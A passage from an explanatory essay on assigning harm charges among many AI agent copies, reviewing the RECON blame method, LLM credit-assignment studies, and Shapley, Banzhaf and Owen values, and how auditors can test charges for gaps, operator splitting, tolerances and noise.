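Training may not reach this probability by itself. When copies share weights, each adjustment slightly changes how all of them behave. If the copies start out visiting the website less than about 44% of the time, training on difference rewards would settle near 36%. If they start out visiting it more often, the website is already failing almost every time, so slightly fewer visits would only mean fewer completed errands, and training would push the probability up to 100%. The designer would have to compare very different policies, such as 36% and 100%, to see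 that 36% is better.

### RECON: dividing a joint penalty among robots

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) built a divided charge into robots' objectives and tested it. The paper assumed that each robot does little or no harm alone and that the harm comes from their combined actions. In its main example, one robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor causes no problem, but several doing so at once block the way for human workers.

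The RECON method has four steps. Each robot first works out the best way to do its own task. A central monitor then estimates the penalty for what the robots would do together. If the penalty is above a set tolerance, a second component divides it among the robots. Finally, each robot plans again with its share of the penalty as a second objective, which counts only after the task.

To divide the penalty, RECON asks how much of it each robot could have avoided alone. Let J be the joint penalty, Jmax the largest joint penalty possible, and Jᵢ the lowest penalty that robot i could have brought about by changing only what it controls, such as the size of its shelf. Robot i's blame is

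Bᵢ = J · bᵢ / (sum of all the b's), where bᵢ = ½ · [Jmax + ε + (J − Jᵢ)]

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Rustagi and Saisubramanian compare only changes that matter to the harm. Moving a robot to a different spot, for example, would not show the effect of its large shelf.

Identical copies always have the same b, so each pays J/n, the average charge. When all 1,000 copies take down the website, no copy could have lowered the penalty alone, so J − Jᵢ is zero. But Jmax is $1,000, so each b is about 500 and each copy pays 1,000 × 500/500,000 = $1. The stability results for the average charge therefore also apply to RECON if only the copies that sent requests share the penalty.

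That condition matters because the Jmax term also gives blame to bystanders. Suppose another 1,000 copies were running but sent no requests. None of them could have prevented the outage either, so they have the same b as the others, and all 2,000 copies pay $0.50. A copy would then gain nothing by staying away. The corridor example has a milder version of this problem. If ten of 25 robots carry large shelves and the penalty's scale factors are all 1, a robot that carries nothing gets over 90% as much blame as a robot that carries a large shelf.

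RECON's penalty only affects a robot's choice between equally good ways of doing its task, so the robot takes the route with less blame even if the difference is tiny. A web agent that weighs the benefit of an errand against a charge would need the differences in blame to be the right size.

### How RECON performed

The simulations used a logarithmic penalty, on the reasoning that it makes little difference whether ten or eleven robots block a corridor. For one type of harm, the penalty is β · log(α·N + 1), where N is the number of robots involved and α and β set the scale. With α = 1 and β of about 145, this is the website's saturating curve. Taken literally, the formula gives the first robot the largest effect, which fits poorly with the assumption that a robot alone does almost no harm. RECON has therefore not been tested on a harm with a sharp threshold like the outage.

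Rustagi and Saisubramanian tried the method in three simulated worlds, with five versions of each:

- Underwater robots collect chemical samples, and several of them carrying samples close to coral may damage it.
- Kitchen robots cook soup while a fifth of the team cleans, and food must stay away from smelly garbage bins.
- Warehouse robots move shelves, and several large shelves in one narrow corridor block human workers.

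The experiments compared RECON with robots that ignored side effects, a version of difference rewards, and the considerate reward. The considerate reward, adapted from a 2022 method by Alamdari and colleagues, is a weighted sum of a robot's own task reward and a term for the part of the joint penalty that falls on the other robots. The two weights are called "selfish" and "care".

When half of the robots changed their plans, RECON had lower penalties than these alternatives in all three worlds and for every team size. Changing only the plans of the robots with the most blame often reduced the harm considerably. Some harm remained even when every robot replanned, because the task took priority and sometimes could not be done well without side effects. With 100 robots, RECON took about 4 minutes for the underwater world, 12 for the warehouse and 205 for the kitchen, while difference rewards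 took about 3, 10 and 174 minutes.

Two small wheeled robots then made deliveries in a real room, on a map where they could not avoid harmful states entirely.

| Method | Harmful states met | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40.33% | 5.42 |
| Difference reward | 38.86% | 6.73 |
| Considerate reward | 46.83% | 4.77 |
| RECON | 10.33% | 5.33 |

The difference reward was hardly better than no correction, and the considerate reward was worse. Rustagi and Saisubramanian think that with so few robots, each robot's joint penalty was small, which made the robots less cautious.

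The RECON figure is for an extended version that was also trained on imagined alternatives to predict penalties in situations the robots had not yet met. The other methods had no such step, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from the blame formula. The difference reward was also unusual because, as printed, it subtracts the largest penalty the robot could have caused, while RECON subtracts the smallest. Its weak result is therefore little evidence about difference rewards in general.

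Several of RECON's requirements would be hard to meet on the open web. The monitor has to know what causes harm and how much, either from its designers or from human feedback, and a designer may not know that the volunteers' limit is 400. One central system must observe every agent, which is impossible if the copies belong to different companies. Each robot's movements and task reward must be independent of the others'. Because the task always comes first, a copy that can finish its errand only by visiting the website would visit it however large the charge. The largest test had 100 simulated robots.

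In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems using Distributed Coordination*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues had the agents coordinate among themselves to reduce joint side effects. Rustagi and Saisubramanian considered this approach too slow for large teams.

### Credit among language-model agents

By 2026 much of the research on credit assignment concerned teams of language models. Most of it studies how to divide rewards for success, but the same methods could divide a penalty, and redundancy causes the same problem in both cases.

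In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on maths problems. One model, the Thinker, writes out reasoning, and the other, the Solver, gives the answer. The Thinker's reward is the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, this reward is zero, whereas a shared reward would have reinforced whatever the Thinker wrote. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (2025) described a similar problem in methods that grade each step, where free-riding goes unpenalized if every step of a successful run counts as valid.

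Li and colleagues also proved that subtracting the score without the agent leaves the average direction of training unchanged, as long as that score doesn't depend on what the agent just did. The subtraction can make training less noisy without changing its goal. For the website, difference rewards could therefore teach the copies faster but wouldn't lead them away from the outage.

The gains in accuracy were small and uneven. The new reward beat the shared one for all four models by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on a test of 500 maths problems under one training algorithm. Under another algorithm, one model's score fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. On a smaller set of contest problems, one model improved from 25% to 35% and another dropped from 57.5% to 45%. The comparison slightly favours the new reward because the method used extra computation to score the Solver alone.

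Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, measured how often the leave-one-out method agrees with the Shapley value, which they could calculate exactly for teams of four to six agents. The two methods' rankings of the agents had an average correlation of 0.66 to 0.82, depending on how they changed each agent. The leave-one-out method used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. It did best when one agent was essential, such as the only one that wrote code.

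The leave-one-out method and the Shapley value stopped agreeing when two agents had the same role. In a test of office tasks, the team included two identical specialists in customer records and email, and adding the second brought no further improvement. The leave-one-out method gave most of the agents scores near zero, and its correlation with the Shapley value fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. Two copies are therefore enough for redundancy to hide a contribution. The Shapley value does account for redundant agents, but a penalty based on it can charge an agent more for behaving better.

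Lu and colleagues also tried asking a language model to judge how the team would have done without a given agent, instead of running the team again without it. On a planning test, the model was wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success where the reduced team failed. More capable models were not reliably better judges. A monitor that estimated each copy's charge this way could be badly wrong, even where redundancy is not a problem.

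Inferring blame from what the agents wrote can also go wrong. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which three agents answer a medical question, and the answer loses points if it does not clearly advise against cannabinoid patches. When the agents were run, every combination made this mistake, including each agent alone. The failure was therefore overdetermined, but the inference method blamed only agent B.

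Charges also affect training only if they vary with behaviour. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a system in which agents ask each other for missing information. An agent loses 0.10 for making an invalid request or for leaving an answerable one pending, so the penalty goes to whichever agent caused the delay. Each turn also carries a 0.05 penalty. But the training compares several possible responses to the same situation and reinforces those that score above the average, so a penalty that all of them share cancels out and has no effect. A $1 charge that each copy paid whether or not it visited the website would cancel out in the same way.

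A designer can avoid some of these difficulties by charging for each request as it happens, before anyone knows whether there will be an outage. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), frequent rewards for individual steps leave little credit to divide afterwards, while a single reward at the end needs a strong method of dividing it, such as the Shapley value. For the website, a charge per request is simple to apply, but the designer has to set it in advance.

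*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts such a price automatically, so a designer doesn't have to tune μ by hand. Each agent earns its difference reward for the task, and a separate penalty covers collisions. After every round, the weight on an agent's penalty goes up if the agent's safety score was too low and down if the score was better than required. This method would help with the website only if the safety score measured the total load or the outage itself, because a charge of $0 stays at $0 whatever its weight.

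For very large populations, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) divides a change in the outcome among the agents by the method behind Aumann–Shapley prices. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents, so it is practical for a million of them. But the method requires the outcome to change smoothly with the agents' actions, so the designer would again have to replace the outage's jump with a steep rise.

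## Checking the charges for gaps, gaming and noise

Charges that look reasonable for each copy can still leave the volunteers paying most of the total, or let an operator cut its share by counting its agents differently. An auditor can find these faults by recalculating the charges under changed conditions.

### Do the charges add up?

The auditor can start by adding up the charges and comparing the sum with the harm. The table does this for the website outage.

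| Rule | Charge per copy, 1,000 acting | Sum, 1,000 acting | Sum, 400 acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Average | $1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Degree of responsibility × loss | $1.66 | about $1,664 | $400,000 |
| Shapley value | $1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the charges add up to less than the harm, the volunteers bear part of the loss. A total above the harm makes the copies pay for more harm than they did, but this can be acceptable. Leave-one-out charges on the convex curve, for example, add up to more than the harm and still give each copy the right incentive.

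The auditor should repeat the sum for several numbers of copies and on a curve with a jump. Leave-one-out charges add up exactly on the proportional curve, so a test on that curve alone would not show that they can fail to add up on others. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that giving every agent a score of zero satisfies all their conditions for a blame rule except adding up. Such a rule never overcharges anyone, treats equal agents equally and never penalises better behaviour, so an auditor who skipped the sum might find nothing wrong with it.

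Charges can add up to the full loss and still fall on the wrong copies. Designers can estimate the Shapley value by sampling random orders of the copies and measuring the loss each copy adds when it joins. In any one order, these added losses sum to the whole loss, so charges based on a single order would total exactly $1,000 even though one copy would pay all of it and the other 999 would pay nothing.

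### Can an operator lower its bill by splitting or merging?

Suppose a $1,000 loss happens only if operators A and B both act. The Shapley value charges each $500, because it assigns the whole loss to whichever acts second and averages over the two possible orders.

Now suppose A runs nine interchangeable copies, any one of which is enough, together with B, to cause the harm. There are ten contributors, and B pays the whole $1,000 unless it arrives first, which has a 1 in 10 chance. If B does arrive first, the next arrival pays. B's charge is therefore 9/10 × $1,000 = $900, and A's nine copies share the other $100, or about $11.11 each. A has shifted $400 of its bill to B without changing the harm.

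Splitting one agent into copies can also raise its operator's bill. If either operator alone could cause the loss, the first to arrive pays. If A runs nine copies, each able to cause the loss alone, there is a 9 in 10 chance that one of them arrives first, so A's bill rises from $500 to $900. A's bill rises by the same amount if the loss requires B and all nine copies, because the last to arrive then pays. In both cases A would save $400 by presenting its copies as one agent, so the auditor has to test merging as well as splitting.

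| What causes the loss | A's bill as one agent | Nine copies, Shapley | Nine copies, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and any one of A's copies | $500 | $100 | $17.58 |
| B and all nine of A's copies | $500 | $900 | $17.58 |
| B alone, or any one of A's copies alone | $500 | $900 | $17.58 |

Under the Banzhaf index, A gains by splitting in all three cases. Each of A's copies changes the outcome in only one of the 512 possible groups of the other nine contributors, so each copy pays $1,000/512, or about $1.95.

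Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, studied splitting in games where a group wins if its members' combined weight reaches a quota, much as the website fails if the combined load reaches its limit. In their general version of the case where B needs any one of A's copies, splitting into N copies cuts A's total share by a factor of (N + 1)/2, which is 5 for nine copies. They described this as a loss for A because they were dividing payments, but it is a saving when the shares are of a bill.

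They also proved that deciding whether a split would raise a player's share is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. But it was easy in the random games they generated, which had 5 to 24 players. They tried every way of dividing a player's weight into two whole numbers. In more than 95% of the games, at least one split raised the player's Shapley share, but in most settings over 70% of the splits lowered it. An operator that wanted a smaller bill could therefore usually have got one by picking a split at random.

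### Dividing among operators before copies

One fix is to divide the loss among the operators first, then divide each operator's share among its own copies. This is the Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) explains it as two rounds of the Shapley value, one between groups and one within each group. The first round is called the quotient game, which *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) defines as a game where the value of a set of groups is what all their members would produce together.

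In the example, A and B are then the only contributors in the first round, so each owes $500 in all three cases. A's nine copies pay about $55.56 each. According to *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025), the shares under the Owen value still sum to the total, and equal groups get equal shares, as do equal members of the same group.

The repair can charge equal copies differently if they are in different groups. For the operators who run 500, 300 and 200 copies, the first round charges $667, $167 and $167, or $1.33, $0.56 and $0.83 per copy. The largest operator can still cut its bill from $667 to $500 by splitting into two companies. The repair stops an operator from gaining by splitting its agent only if the auditor knows which copies belong to which operator.

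### What data markets found about copying

Researchers have studied the same problem in markets for AI training data, where a seller can copy a dataset and sell it again under another name. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers each earn half the revenue. If one copies her data once, her share under the Shapley value rises to two-thirds, although the copy improves nothing.

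Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, call a payment rule replication robust if a seller's total payment never rises when she copies her data. They assumed that each contributor adds less to a larger group and that a duplicate adds nothing to a group that already has the original. In their example, a seller's Shapley payment rises from 2 to about 2.33 after one duplication, and further duplicates push it toward 3, the amount she would earn alone. Her Banzhaf payment stays at 2 after the first duplicate and then falls toward zero. Her leave-one-out payment drops to zero after the first duplication, because removing either the original or the duplicate no longer changes the group's value.

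Han and colleagues therefore count the Banzhaf and leave-one-out rules as robust, and the Shapley value as not robust. This ranking reverses for harm bills, because a payment that shrinks as a seller adds copies gives her no reason to cheat, but a charge that shrinks gives an operator a reason to launch more copies. When harm has diminishing returns, duplicating an agent never lowers its operator's Shapley charge. This is why A's bill rose to $900 when either operator alone could cause the loss. The protection disappears when B needs any one of A's copies, because A then adds nothing without B and $1,000 with it, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

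*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) kept the Shapley value but changed the measure of each group's worth. In the test, one party had images of the digits 0 and 8, and another had images of 2 and 8 and made up to four replicas of itself. When a group's worth was measured by its model's accuracy, the combined share of the copier and its replicas grew and the honest party's share fell. Under the new measure, the two parties' shares stayed equal.

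Burnat and Davidson (2026) proved in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that no rule can pay every reported identity its exact Shapley value and also stop providers from gaining by splitting into several identities. Their fix resembles the Owen value but forms groups from evidence, such as how similar two pieces of data are. In a simulated market with eight data providers, duplicating data under false names multiplied a provider's Shapley payment by 1.74. Grouping near-identical data first reduced the multiple to 0.96, so duplicating earned slightly less than behaving honestly.

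Grouping data by similarity did not help when a provider split its data into separate parts and sold them under three names. The payment was still 1.61 times the honest one, and only knowing the true owner reduced the ratio to 1.00. A looser standard of similarity raised it to 1.84 because it grouped the data of independent providers.

AI copies make this kind of evidence even less reliable. Copies of one model look alike whoever runs them, so grouping by similarity would put rival operators' copies together. An operator could also split one job among nine copies, and their requests would look unrelated. The auditor would need ownership records, which Arbel and colleagues' thin identity is meant to provide.

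### Does a tolerance apply to each copy or to the total?

The auditor can test a tolerance by giving the same work to one agent and then splitting it among many copies. On the proportional curve, with a $5 tolerance per copy, 1,000 copies would pay nothing, while a single agent doing the same work would pay $1,000. All the main rules except the degree of responsibility charge $1 per copy on this curve, so if the total charge under one of them falls when more copies share the work, the tolerance is the cause.

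The harm that goes uncharged is at most the number of copies times the tolerance. With a $5 tolerance, that is $5,000 for 1,000 copies and $150,000 for 30,000. Applying the tolerance to each operator's total doesn't solve the problem if operators can split into several companies. An operator with 700 copies could register 175 companies with four copies each, and each company would do only $4 of harm, which is under the tolerance. RECON, the method for teams of robots, avoids this by comparing the joint penalty with the tolerance before dividing it.

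Rounding and time limits can have the same effect as a tolerance. If a billing system rounds each charge to the nearest cent, a million copies that each do $0.004 of harm would do $4,000 of harm and pay nothing. If a $5 allowance resets every day, a copy that does $4 of harm a day could do $1,460 of harm in a year without paying.

### Could the test have detected the effect?

When a test reports that removing a copy changes nothing, the copy may have been redundant, or the test may have been too small to show its effect. Suppose the total harm varies from run to run with a standard deviation of $100, and the auditor wants to detect a reduction of $1, one part in a thousand of the $1,000 total. The auditor needs about this many runs with the copy, and the same number without it:

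runs on each side ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation / effect)²

This gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none.

| Copies removed | Effect if harm is proportional | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | about 157,000 |
| 10 | $10 | about 1,570 |
| 100 | $100 | about 16 |

A test with 100 runs on each side could reliably detect only effects of about $40 or more. If it detects no effect, the auditor should record the charge as "less than about $40", not as $0. Removing many copies at once makes the effect easier to detect when harm is proportional to the number of copies, but it doesn't help with the outage. Removing 100 of the 1,000 copies leaves the website down, so even a million runs would show no difference.

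Detecting an effect on the probability of an outage takes still more runs. If the number of other copies that act is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, the website goes down 60.0% of the time without this copy and 60.1% with it. Detecting that difference would take about 3.8 million runs with the copy and another 3.8 million without it. At one minute per run, the testing would take about 14 years.

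Replaying exactly the same traffic in a simulator, with and without the copy, can avoid most of this work. The two results differ in about 1 replay in 1,000, so about 3,000 replays give a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference. Estimating how often the results differ takes more replays. The method requires a simulator whose results do not vary for other reasons, so it cannot be used on a live website.

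Estimating a share precisely also takes many samples. To estimate a player's Shapley share to within ε, with at most a δ chance of a larger error, Aziz and colleagues used a formula that requires ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) random orders. With ε at 0.001 and δ at 1 in 100,000, that is about 6.1 million orders. Each order required only some arithmetic, but they ran so many experiments that they used 250 processor cores. The method would be impractical if each order required a trial on a real website.

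### How stable the rules are under noise

Some rules magnify noise more than others. In Burnat and Davidson's simulated market, the effect of splitting on leave-one-out payments had a standard error of about 0.4 even after 50 repetitions, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for Shapley payments. The leave-one-out results were too uncertain to show whether duplicating data was profitable.

*Data Banzhaf* (2022) compared semivalues, which are rules that average a contributor's marginal effects using weights that depend only on group size. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index are both semivalues. The paper compared them by safety margin, the most noise a rule can tolerate before any two clearly different contributors swap places in the ranking. The Banzhaf index had the largest margin of all semivalues.

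*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) tested a different disturbance, a change in the measure of a model's performance. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the Banzhaf index had a stability score of 0.57 and the Shapley value 0.17. On a dataset about wine, the scores were 0.68 and 0.21. The Banzhaf index scored highest on most datasets, and the differences were sometimes small. These tests don't show how much the results would vary if the researcher repeated the same measurement.

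Both studies are mainly about rankings, which matter when a buyer chooses the best data. There is nothing to rank among 1,000 identical copies, so the auditor needs to know whether the amount charged is right. The Banzhaf index charges almost nothing in total for the website outage, however stable its rankings are. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that methods assigning more total blame were typically less robust to uncertainty about how the agents behaved. They noted that giving every agent zero blame is perfectly robust. An auditor should therefore compare the stability only of rules that collect similar totals.
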